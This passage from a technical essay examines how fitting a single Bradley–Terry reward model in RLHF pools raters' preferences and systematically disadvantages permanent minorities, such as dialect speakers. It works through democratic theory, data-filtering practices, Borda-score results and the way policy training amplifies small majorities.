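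Allies elsewhere would have to be users of another model in which the group's preferences prevail. Like-minded people often live near each other, so a national minority can be a majority in some districts. The group's share need not vary this way between pools of raters. If ten developers each recruited 100 raters at random from a population in which the group makes up 12%, there would be practically no chance that it formed a majority in any pool, and its preferences would lose in much the same way in all ten models.

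Even if another model served a minority well, it would help that minority less than a sympathetic legislator from another district would. Legislators from different districts vote on laws that apply to all of them, but no similar process sets a common policy for different models. A model that writes good dialect helps users of another model only if they switch.

The assumption of shared interests holds best for questions with correct answers, since nearly everybody who asks for a sum, a date or working code wants it to be correct. If raters disagree about which answer is correct, their disagreement is Madison's case of "mere opinion", and those who lose the vote still benefit from a true answer.

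A test that often identifies this case is whether a minority should change its mind on learning that it is outnumbered. A rater who finds that 88 others got a different total has good reason to check her arithmetic, but a dialect speaker who finds that 88 others prefer standard replies has learned nothing about which reply suits her. Even on questions of fact, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about inferring that a minority is wrong because it is outnumbered. It says this seems to demand "obedience of thought", and notes that scientists in a minority do not usually conclude that they are wrong.

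Many answers involve both kinds of question. Two people who ask how much of a medicine to give a child want the same correct dose, but they may want it explained in different dialects or tones. A reward model gives the whole answer one score. Raters can all agree on the dose while the majority's preferences determine the wording.

A shared interest in the truth also does not make the majority right. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the premise that human feedback is noisy but basically truthful. They model each evaluator's rating as the sum of a true value, a personal bias and random error:

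$$r^{(m)} = R^{*} + b_m + \epsilon^{(m)}$$

Here *m* labels the evaluator, R* is the true value of an action, b is the bias and ε is the error. Averaging tends to cancel random errors, but not a bias that most evaluators share. If most of them reward flattery, an algorithm that learns well from their ratings will settle on flattery, and its losses against the true value will grow for as long as it runs.

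Ghasemi and Crowley propose occasionally checking evaluators against facts or safety rules that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Each check reduces an evaluator's weight by a factor that depends on how far the rating was from the right answer. Suppose eight in ten evaluators are biased, and each check cuts their combined weight relative to the others by about 10%. After 50 checks, the biased evaluators have less than 3% of the total weight. Ghasemi and Crowley claim that their method can find the true objective even when 80% of the evaluators are adversarial.

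This could protect an honest minority from a mistaken majority, but only on matters with a true answer. The formula has one R* for everybody. If a dialect speaker prefers dialect replies, the formula has to treat either her preference or that of the other 88 as a bias, depending on which disagrees with R*. It can't represent two groups who want different things when neither is biased. Ghasemi and Crowley drop the assumption that errors cancel out but keep the assumption of uniform preferences, which Madison called fictitious.

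### Objections to the comparison with voting

Most raters are not people the finished model will answer. A developer hires them to do a job, and a rater whose choices go against the majority has not lost anything she had a right to. The complaint therefore belongs to the users they stand in for, since dialect-speaking users get the same stiff replies whether or not they rated anything. Proceduralists' best defence is to tell an outvoted citizen that she had the same vote as everyone else, but they cannot say this to most users, who never had a vote.

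The objection does show that a user's claim is weaker than a citizen's. Some arguments for democratic equality in the encyclopedia start from the fact that political decisions involve force. A chatbot cannot tax or imprison anybody, and its developer never promised customers an equal say. Users who dislike its replies may have grounds to complain of poor service even if nobody has treated them as inferiors. The difference is smaller where people cannot avoid the model, for instance if a benefits office answered enquiries only through a chatbot.

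A law also has to bind everyone alike, whereas a model can give different users different answers. Ten argues that some matters, such as sex between consenting adults, may not belong in a collective decision at all. The style of a private reply matters much less, but the same reasoning applies, because a reply in one person's dialect takes nothing from anyone else. This makes outvoting the minority harder to justify. Taking turns would still disappoint one side each time, while separate answers could in principle give everyone the one they prefer.

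That possibility helps no one until a developer builds a system that uses it. A single reward model that knows nothing about the user gives an answer the same score for everybody. Personalization, which adapts replies to each user, may or may not work well in practice. It also would not end the conflict between groups, because some text, such as a summary at the top of a public web page, has one version for all its readers.

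Users can switch chatbots far more easily than citizens can emigrate, and a user who can switch to a better model has a weak complaint against a worse one. But switching helps only if the alternatives differ, and models trained on similar raters may not differ. Departures can also make things worse for those who stay. If a developer trains its model on choices collected from its own users, and half of a 12% minority leaves while everyone else stays, the group's share of the remaining users falls to about 6%.

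Some minorities are wrong, and some want things that would hurt other people. Being outvoted gives nobody a claim to false medical advice or help with a burglary. *When Should the Majority Rule?* usefully separates elections and ordinary laws, which majorities may decide, from individual liberties and the democratic process, which they may not override. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026), replying to a critic, accepts limits on majorities when those limits protect rights, but opposes arrangements that let a partisan minority rule over everyone else.

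By that standard, dialect speakers could not demand a veto over how a model answers other people. They could still demand dialect replies to their own questions, because those give them no power over anybody. The test for harm should also apply to majorities, whose preferences can be just as mistaken. It also matters who applies the test. Ten summarises Christiano's view that people's beliefs about important matters tend to be biased towards their own interests. A developer that lets the same majority decide which minority preferences are harmful therefore still has the original problem.

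### Who decides what counts as a group

Even if permanent minorities have a fair complaint, there must be a way to tell which groups count. Abizadeh would identify them by social position, such as language, ethnicity, race, class or region, when that position leads members to want similar things. Otherwise, he thinks, democratic equality would absurdly require compensating political eccentrics such as libertarians and Bolsheviks, who can lose every vote without having a claim to special procedures.

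Ingham and Kolodny doubt that he can exclude them. They imagine 1,000,000 voters who always follow the Bolshevik leadership and 2,000,001 who always vote the other way. Each Bolshevik is as reliably outnumbered as a member of an ethnic minority would be. If being outnumbered means lacking power for the member of the ethnic minority, it means the same for the Bolshevik. There may be good reasons to worry more about race than about Bolshevism, such as a history of injustice, but the vote count does not provide one.

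Guinier answered that voters should define their own groups by how they vote, as cumulative voting allows. The equivalent in preference training would be to group raters by their choices, as researchers have tried, rather than by preset ethnic or regional categories.

This avoids a mistake that using a list would cause. Suppose 8 of 12 dialect speakers in a pool want replies in dialect, while the other 4 prefer a machine to write to them in the standard language. Treating all 12 as a bloc would give the 4 something they don't want. It would also leave out anyone outside the 12 who grew up with the dialect and likes to read it.

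But Guinier's voters knew they were voting and could choose their allies. Raters who make similar choices may never have heard of one another, and an analyst has to decide how alike their choices must be to make them a group. Some apparent groups may be tired workers who always pick the first answer, or people who prefer flattery. The analyst can't always tell from choices alone which groups have a grievance.

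## How fitting one reward model assumes that raters are alike

An analyst who wants to group raters by their choices needs to know which choices came from the same person. The usual way of fitting a reward model does not use that information, even when the developer has it.

### The formula without a rater

If r(x, y) is again the score of answer y to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

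$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one. To fit the reward model, the developer takes all n recorded choices and looks for the scores that make the whole record as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, that probability is

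$$L(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The score depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the rater. Multiplying the probabilities also treats all choices as independent, even when the same rater made many of them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call the missing rater term an assumption of "preference uniformity". Written out for a rater u, it is

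$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \quad \text{for all } u.$$

They think this assumption may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but not for style. DPO makes the same assumption, because it replaces the scores with ratios of probabilities and leaves the rest of the likelihood unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry model does not require raters to be alike. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lets scores differ between users, assuming only that users in the same cluster share them. This adds just one subscript to the notation, but the developer then has to estimate several sets of scores from the same number of choices and work out who belongs to which cluster.

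The standard formula can also be read as allowing raters to differ, as long as their differences have no pattern. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a randomly sampled annotator who has a personal bias about each answer and picks whichever answer seems better to her. The formula follows if the biases are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like. A permanent minority violates this independence, because a rater who prefers dialect on one prompt will probably prefer it on the next.

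### Three populations with one score gap

Suppose that A is a standard-language answer and B a dialect one. Of all raters, 88% choose A with probability 0.9, and the other 12% choose it with probability 0.1. The overall chance that a rater chooses A is

$$0.88 \times 0.9 + 0.12 \times 0.1 = 0.804.$$

If A wins k of n choices and d is the gap between the scores, the log-likelihood is k log σ(d) + (n − k) log(1 − σ(d)). It is highest when σ(d) = k/n, so the fitted chance that A is chosen equals A's share of the choices. A share of 0.804 gives a gap of ln(0.804/0.196), or 1.41.

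The fitted model still predicts that raters will choose B about one time in five, so Li and colleagues' description of this result as equivalent to majority voting is slightly misleading. However, training the policy can then lead it to produce A every time.

Very different populations produce the same gap. Everyone might choose A 80.4% of the time, or 60.8% of raters might always choose A while the other 39.2% have no preference and toss a coin because they must pick something.

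| Population | A's share of choices | Fitted score gap | Raters who choose B on at least 8 of 10 such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters alike | 80.4% | 1.41 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| Fixed minority of 12% | 80.4% | 1.41 | 11% |
| 39.2% indifferent | 80.4% | 1.41 | 2% |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both. The three rows are only a few of the possibilities. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out that once a developer drops the raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same shares.

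The fitted rate of 80.4% describes the majority fairly well, at 9.6 percentage points from its true rate, but it is 70.4 points from the minority's true rate. Each group's error is the other group's share multiplied by the 80-point gap between their true rates. The smaller group therefore always has the larger error, and its error grows with the majority's share, as Li and colleagues prove.

The three populations differ only in the last column of the table. With a fixed minority, any two contested choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.43, whereas in the first row they have none. The likelihood doesn't reflect this difference, and a developer could shuffle the raters' names across the entire record without changing it.

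Ignoring the correlation makes the 80.4% look better supported than it is, but does not bias the figure, which comes out right if the raters are a large random sample. If 100 raters each make ten such choices, their 1,000 choices are about as informative about the population's taste for standard replies as 200 independent choices. In real data, one rater can supply more than ten comparisons. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documents, reports that the contractors who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers without ties yields 36 pairs, all reflecting one person's taste.

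Different minority tastes can also be correlated with each other. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style. If 12% of people are in the minority on each and the three tastes are unrelated, only about one person in 580 is in the minority on all three. If the same people hold all three minority tastes, 12% of people are. Fitting the three tastes separately would give the same scores in both cases.

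### A trace left by three answers

When a prompt has only two answers, a single score gap can match any split between them, but three answers are harder to fit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) states that a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce a set of pairwise choices if and only if each answer can be given a positive number such that the odds of choosing one answer over another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds of A over C must therefore equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C.

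A mixture of groups usually breaks this rule, even when each group obeys it. Suppose the majority prefers A to B and B to C at odds of nine to one for each pair, and therefore A to C at 81 to one. The minority has exactly the reverse preferences. In the pooled data, A beats B in 80.4% of choices and B beats C in 80.4%, so the rule predicts that A beats C in 94.4%. The true figure is 87.1%, because the minority almost never chooses A over C. If raters judge all three pairs equally often, the best single set of scores puts the two closer pairs too low, at about 76%, and A over C too high, at about 91%.

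So disagreement can be detected even in an anonymous file, but a developer would need many judgments of the same answers to notice it. The misfit wouldn't identify anyone, and it could also come from individual raters whose own judgments don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Strength of preference

If the 12% minority found the standard answer nearly unacceptable and chose it once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, the minority's own score gap would move from −2.2 to −6.9. The pooled share of A would fall only from 80.4% to 79.2%, and the pooled gap from 1.41 to 1.34. Even if the minority never chose A, the pooled gap would still round to 1.34. Raters who already choose B nine times in ten can barely express a stronger preference, because each choice counts once.

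With a larger minority, the pooled gap can even point the other way from the average of the groups' own gaps. Take a split of 75 to 25, with the same majority and the strongly opposed minority:

$$0.75 \times 2.20 + 0.25 \times (-6.91) \approx -0.08.$$

This average slightly favours B, but the pooled share of A is 67.5%, which gives a gap of 0.73 in favour of A. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain that such reversals can happen because σ is nonlinear. Converting people's average probability to a gap is different from averaging their gaps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states the general consequence, that nobody can learn the average score from anonymous choices.

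The average of −0.08 doesn't establish that B is the better answer, because a small change in the minority's choices would reverse it. If they chose A twice in a thousand times instead of once, the average would favour A by about 0.09. The calculation also assumes that strength of preference can be compared between people, so that a gap of 6.9 for one rater means about three times as much as a gap of 2.3 for another. But a score gap measures how consistently someone chooses, and a rater may be very consistent about something she considers trivial or waver over something that matters a great deal to her. The example shows that a pooled gap can't be read as average satisfaction, but it doesn't supply a better measure.

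Someone who accepts the comparison could ask each rater the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed to rank answers by average utility grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, provided the developer samples enough people and tasks. But their proof assumes that repeated choices are independent, and a person who sees the same two answers ten times will probably remember which one she picked. Existing data also contains few repetitions. LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

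Finding out which types of rater exist may require less data. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the mix of types, under mild assumptions about its structure, but one is not.

### Removing disagreement before the fit

Developers often discard some disagreement before fitting a reward model. The simplest way is to drop the raters' identities. Li and colleagues note that the people fitting the model often have the raters' identifiers, so dropping them is frequently a choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with four judgments on each, drawn from 227 annotators. To simulate typical RLHF data, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. They then tested the reward models against the majority's label, so a model that correctly predicted a dissenter's choice would be marked wrong.

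Training on majority labels hides the minority and also makes the reward model more confident. In the example with an 88% majority and a 12% minority, A wins 80.4% of single choices. If three randomly drawn raters judge each pair and the developer records only the winner, A wins 90% of the time and the reward gap rises from 1.41 to 2.20. With panels of five, A wins 94.5% of the time and the gap reaches 2.85. This increase helps on questions of fact, but it also occurs on matters of taste.

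Screening can remove dissenters before they label any data. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI chose its roughly 40 InstructGPT labelers partly by how well they agreed with the developers, both on flagging sensitive content and on ranking answers. Suppose one in five items on a screening test is contested, and the developers side with the majority. A careful majority rater might agree with the developers on 90% of items, contested or not. An equally careful minority rater would agree on 90% of the ordinary items but only 10% of the contested ones, and score 74%. On a long test, a pass mark of 80% would exclude nearly the whole minority, so its preferences would be almost absent from the data rather than just outvoted.

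In its 2022 project, by contrast, Anthropic chose prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement, hoping to get more varied data. It dropped ties and the weakest preferences, which probably matters less to a minority with firm views. All the raters were based in the United States and 68% were white, so skipping an agreement test did not by itself produce a broad pool.

The major companies have published much less since these papers. Chalkidis found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, both released in 2025, do not explain whether or how the companies used human preference data. Developers also increasingly train on choices generated by other models. Such data may contain no disagreement between people, though someone still had to decide what the judging model should prefer. In October 2026, Aiyer and Shao still described fitting a single Bradley–Terry model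 as the standard procedure, but they were describing the field, not any particular company's pipeline.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which is openly published, gives a better view of how filtering works. NVIDIA built its dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people scored each pair of answers from −3 (strong preference for the first) to 3 (strong preference for the second). The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. If even those were far apart, they dropped the pair, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something.

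If five annotators give scores of 2, 2, 2, −2 and −3, the rule keeps the three 2s and records a clear, unanimous preference for the second answer. The average of all five is 0.2, which would round to a tie, and the researchers did not train their reward models on ties. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators in the finished dataset and attribute this partly to the filtering. The filter surely also removes careless work, but it cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one with different tastes.

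Other projects filter at different stages. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not reach a consensus. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a "gold" reward model on choices that people had verified, and kept pairs from an unverified pool only if the existing labels agreed with that model and with at least one other automated judge. If the verified choices came mainly from a majority, the minority's choices would tend to fail the check. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes having current reward models rank the answers first, to guide the human annotators. That saves time, but it may also nudge annotators towards what those models had learned.

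### Whether the prompt can stand in for the rater

The main reply is that the score depends on the prompt. Preference uniformity requires raters to agree only about answers to the same prompt, so the preferred kind of answer can vary between prompts. If dialect speakers write in dialect, a reward model can learn to score dialect answers highly on those prompts and standard answers highly on the rest, without any record of who the raters were.

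A single reward model can reflect the preferences of some small groups. Korean prompts make up only about 2% of HelpSteer3-Preference, but English speakers' preferences don't override those of Korean speakers on these prompts. NVIDIA's contractor recruited annotators who were fluent in Korean, and the guidelines told them to penalise answers in an unexpected language, which normally meant any language other than the prompt's. A small group's preferences can prevail here because its prompts are easy to recognise and its own members judge the answers.

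Recognisable prompts are not enough if outsiders judge the responses. Suppose dialect speakers are 12% of the people writing prompts, everyone writes the same number of prompts, and dialect speakers use dialect in 30% of theirs. The choice probabilities are the same as before.

| Prompt | Who judges the answers | Dialect speakers among the judges | Standard answer chosen | Score gap in its favour |
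|---|---|---|---|---|
| In dialect | The person who wrote it | 100% | 10% | −2.20 |
| In dialect | Raters drawn from the whole pool | 12% | 80.4% | 1.41 |
| In standard language | The person who wrote it | 8.7% | 83.0% | 1.59 |

In the second row, the reward model's score takes into account that the prompt is in dialect, but the standard answer still scores higher because most of the judges chose it. With these probabilities, the dialect answer gets the higher score only if dialect speakers make more than half of the judgments on dialect prompts.

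The source of a developer's prompts therefore matters. Anthropic's 2022 raters wrote their own prompts and then chose between the answers, as in the first and third rows. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had submitted, and the annotators hired for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference judged answers to prompts from other people's chatbot conversations. A developer can match annotators to prompts by language, as NVIDIA did, but only for categories it has thought of. For example, NVIDIA's researchers did not separate Simplified from Traditional Chinese when they selected prompts.

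The third row covers prompts that give no sign of the group. Dialect speakers who write in the standard language are mixed in with everyone else, and they make up a smaller share of these prompts than of the population because they write some of their prompts in dialect. The gap against them is therefore slightly larger than if they never used dialect. Many preferences never show in a prompt. Gârbacea mentions the question "What does a wedding look like?", which someone from Lagos and someone from Leeds could type in the same words, and which models tend to answer with Western conventions.

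A user can make the prompt more informative by stating what she wants. This helps even when the raters are outside her group, because most people agree that a model should follow a reasonable instruction. A rater who dislikes dialect can still see that an answer in standard language has ignored a request for dialect. But the rater is much less able to judge whether the dialect is good, and so may reward a crude imitation. The user also has to know that she can ask and remember to do so, while people in the majority get the answers they prefer without asking.

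## Mathematical limits on what one reward model can give a minority

When a prompt gives no sign of who wrote it, a single reward model scores the answers the same way for everybody. Researchers have proved that this can disadvantage a minority in several ways. Some of these disadvantages arise whenever two groups' preferences differ at all, and others only when the groups want opposite things. The distinction matters because few small groups want the opposite of what the majority wants in everything.

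### Averaging two groups' preferences

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal for self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people had chosen between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident, such as killing several young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. The proposal, by Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), was to summarise each person's choices as a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, and to average the lists across the population. The car would score each outcome by multiplying its features by the average weights and adding the results, then pick the outcome with the higher score.

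A list of weights is a vector, which has a direction and a length. Feffer and colleagues assume two groups, and within each group the members all have the same weights. They also assume that the two groups' vectors are equally long and that the outcomes in a pair are equally likely to differ in any direction. The share of pairs on which the groups disagree is then the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees. Groups at 90 degrees have unrelated tastes and disagree on half of all pairs, while groups at 180 degrees disagree on every pair.

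Let α be the minority's share of the population and θ the angle between the groups. The average vector lies between the two, at an angle φ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\theta}.$$

The minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputed pairs. For a minority of 12%, this gives the following figures.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | The same, weighted by how much the minority cares |
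|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 10.5% | 18.4% |
| 90° | 50% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 12% of disputes, and its share falls as the groups move apart. Only the part of its vector at right angles to the majority's can change the average's direction. Any part that points the opposite way shortens the average, which doesn't affect which outcome gets the higher total. At 180 degrees the minority's whole vector points the opposite way, so it has no effect on which outcome wins.

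Counting disputes may understate what the minority gets. The minority wins the pairs on which the majority is nearly indifferent, and at angles up to 90 degrees those are also the disputed pairs the minority cares about most. The last column weights each dispute by the gap between the minority's own scores for the two outcomes. With this weighting, the minority gets more than its proportional share at 60 and 90 degrees, but the weighting no longer helps at 150 degrees. The results at 60 and 90 degrees resemble Guinier's hope that a minority would use its turns where they matter most, although a score gap is a doubtful measure of how much people care.

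A developer who fits a reward model does not average anyone's weights. The result carries over all the same if the reward model is a weighted sum of features. Write a and b for the weights of the majority and the minority, w for the fitted weights, and z for the difference in features between two answers. At the best fit to the pooled choices,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot z)\,z] = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a\cdot z)\,z] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(b\cdot z)\,z].$$

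Because z is equally likely to point in any direction, each of these averages points along its group's vector. If a and b are equally long, w points along (1 − α)a + αb, the average that Feffer and colleagues analysed. A minority with firmer preferences has a longer vector and so more influence on w, but only up to a limit, because no choice probability can exceed 1.

The assumption about z is the least realistic part. A language model writes the answers, so they differ in whatever ways its output varies. If the two answers to a prompt nearly always differ in little except formality, the groups either agree or disagree about formality, regardless of the angle between their overall tastes.

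### Reporting preferences strategically

Feffer and colleagues also consider the case where each group can misreport its weights to move the average closer to its true ones. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal the majority's true weights. So if the two groups reach a pair of reports that neither wants to change (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium), the majority wins every dispute.

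With a 12% minority, the minority's best report points at a right angle to the majority's true vector. The majority answers by leaning about 7.8 degrees the other way, and the two distortions cancel. Such an equilibrium exists whenever

$$\theta < 180^\circ - \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

which is about 172 degrees for a 12% minority and 138 degrees for a 40% minority. Beyond that angle, one group always has a reason to change its report. Strategy therefore costs a 12% minority the 10.5% of disputes it would have won at 60 degrees. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean discourages lying, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

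This can happen without members of a group conspiring. Feffer and colleagues argue that it is enough for individuals to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Hired raters know neither, and they choose between answers rather than submitting weights. The result is more relevant to a public website where an organised campaign can see the current ranking and vote to shift it.

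### A lower bound on the minority's loss

Feffer and colleagues count disputes. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measure instead how far the finished policy falls short of the one a group would have chosen. They score a policy for a group by the average reward it earns on that group's own scores, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The alignment gap is the difference between the score of the best policy for that group alone and the score of the policy that everyone shares. For a group with share α of the raters, they state that

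$$\text{alignment gap} \;\ge\; C\,\varepsilon\,(1-\alpha).$$

The number C depends on the features, on how heavily training penalises movement away from the starting model, and on the smallest probability the policy gives any answer. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. In the earlier example, the majority chooses a standard answer A over a dialect answer B with probability 0.9 and the minority does so with probability 0.1, so ε is 0.8. The bound is positive whenever the groups differ, and it grows as they move apart and as the minority shrinks.

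The proof has three steps.

1. The pooled probability of choosing A is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares. With two groups, the minority's probability therefore differs from the pooled one by (1 − α) times the distance between the groups.
2. Predicted probabilities can change only so fast as the reward model's weights change. A difference in probabilities therefore forces the fitted weights to differ from the minority's true weights.
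3. Different weights lead to different best policies, so the shared policy is not the minority's best.

The third step seems to contain an error. The gap depends on the square of the difference in weights, so the bound should use ε²(1 − α)², but the printed version uses ε(1 − α). Because ε and 1 − α are both below 1, the corrected bound is weaker, and the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In the example, the correction lowers the bound from 0.70C to 0.50C. If the minority chose A with probability 0.7, so that ε was only 0.2, the bound would fall from 0.18C to 0.03C.

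With three or more groups, the theorem requires one group to be the most distant, and ε becomes how much further that group is from some group j than any other group is. Chakraborty and colleagues call the most distant group the minority, whatever its size. If three groups choose A with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the third counts as the minority even if it contains most of the raters.

The impossibility result for training with a single reward model is correct, but the single reward model is only part of the cause. Any policy that gives the same mix of answers to two groups with different preferences must fall short for at least one of them, however the developer trained it. Counting choices differently can move the loss from one group to another, but removing it requires a policy that responds to who is asking.

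### From two answers to many

The first step of that proof also underlies the lemma by Li and colleagues that pooling misrepresents the smaller group more than the larger one. The lemma holds even if both groups prefer A. If the majority chooses A 90% of the time and the minority 70%, the pooled rate is 87.6%, which is 2.4 points from the majority's rate and 17.6 points from the minority's. The lemma holds only if the groups differ in size, though its wording allows equal ones.

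Their other lemma is that the fitted probability of one answer being preferred to another equals the share of raters who chose it. This holds when neither answer appears in any other comparison. With three answers to a prompt, the scores generally cannot match every share, as the earlier example showed.

Halpern and colleagues give a more general result about what the scores then reflect. They trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF. Fix a prompt, and define the Borda score of an answer as the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the best Bradley–Terry fit satisfies

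$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] \quad\text{for every answer } y,$$

where z is a randomly drawn competitor. In other words, the win rate that the model predicts for each answer, averaged over its competitors, equals the actual one. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the reward model ranks the answers in the order of their Borda scores. This is the voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century Frenchman.

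It differs from majority rule, sometimes to a minority's advantage. Suppose a prompt has nine answers: a formal reply A, a good dialect reply B, and seven weaker informal replies. The 88% prefer A to B, and B to the other seven. The 12% like B best and find A so stiff that they would take any of the seven over it. A beats each of its eight competitors in 88% of comparisons, so its Borda score is 0.88. B beats A in only 12% but beats each of the seven every time, which gives it

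$$\frac{0.12 + 7\times 1}{8} = 0.89.$$

The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though 88% of raters prefer A to B. With only six weaker replies, B's score would be 0.874 and A would come first. In general, when preferences follow this pattern, B scores higher than A if the minority's share exceeds one divided by the total number of replies.

The seven weaker replies could be paraphrases of one another. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda-style rules are sensitive to near-duplicates, and that language models produce many of them. Whether a minority gets its preferred answer can therefore depend on how many times the model happened to reword some third answer.

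They also observe that Borda favours answers with broad, moderate support over those that some people love and others dislike. This helps a minority only if an acceptable compromise exists. When the minority's ranking is the exact reverse of the majority's, the pooled ranking is always the majority's, however many answers there are. The minority also loses its advantage if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win (Copeland's rule), and A wins all eight.

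### Average welfare

A Borda score depends on how often people prefer an answer, and only indirectly on how strongly they prefer it. Halpern and colleagues survey recent work on how much welfare can be lost when developers train a policy on such limited information. A simple calculation shows why any guarantee limiting this loss needs an assumption about how strongly people feel.

If the majority's own score gap in favour of A is 2.2 and the minority's gap in favour of B is g, then the average gap in favour of A is

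$$0.88\times 2.2 - 0.12\,g,$$

which turns negative when g exceeds about 16. A minority with that gap would choose A about once in ten million times. If its feelings were stronger still, the average loss from giving everyone A would keep growing, while the pooled share of A would stay at 79.2%. So the possible loss has no limit unless one assumes a ceiling on how strongly people can feel, or puts everyone on the same scale. According to Halpern and colleagues, a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which works directly on pairwise preferences without condensing them into a single score, achieves the best possible guarantees.

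### How policy training enlarges a lead

Training the policy can turn a lead in the reward model's scores into near-certainty, as the earlier example with an 88 to 12 split showed. Papers on RLHF usually write the ideal result of that training as

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is one divided by the β in the earlier version of this formula, so smaller values now mean stronger training. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this implies for two answers. If a share p of raters choose A, the score gap is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the policy's odds become

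$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With p at 0.804 and equal starting probabilities, the odds for A are 4.1 to 1 when β is 1, which matches the raters' choices. When β is 0.1, they are about 1.35 million to 1. For the trained model to give both answers equal probability at this lower β, the starting model's odds would have to be about 1.35 million to 1 for the dialect answer. If the developer had first taken the majority vote of three raters on each pair, the odds for A at a β of 0.1 would be about 3.4 billion to 1.

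Slocum and colleagues report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range even a narrow lead can become overwhelming.

| Raters who choose A | Policy gives A when β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80.4% | 80.4% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

This also happens when no answer has overwhelming support. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the other 45% split 20, 15 and 10 among three other policies. If raters chose between any two of these policies in the same proportions, a model trained with β at 0.1 would recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

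Real models do not reach these extremes, because the formula describes training that has run to its ideal end point with a perfectly fitted reward model. Slocum and colleagues found narrowing in the predicted direction, but far short of odds of a million to one. When they asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

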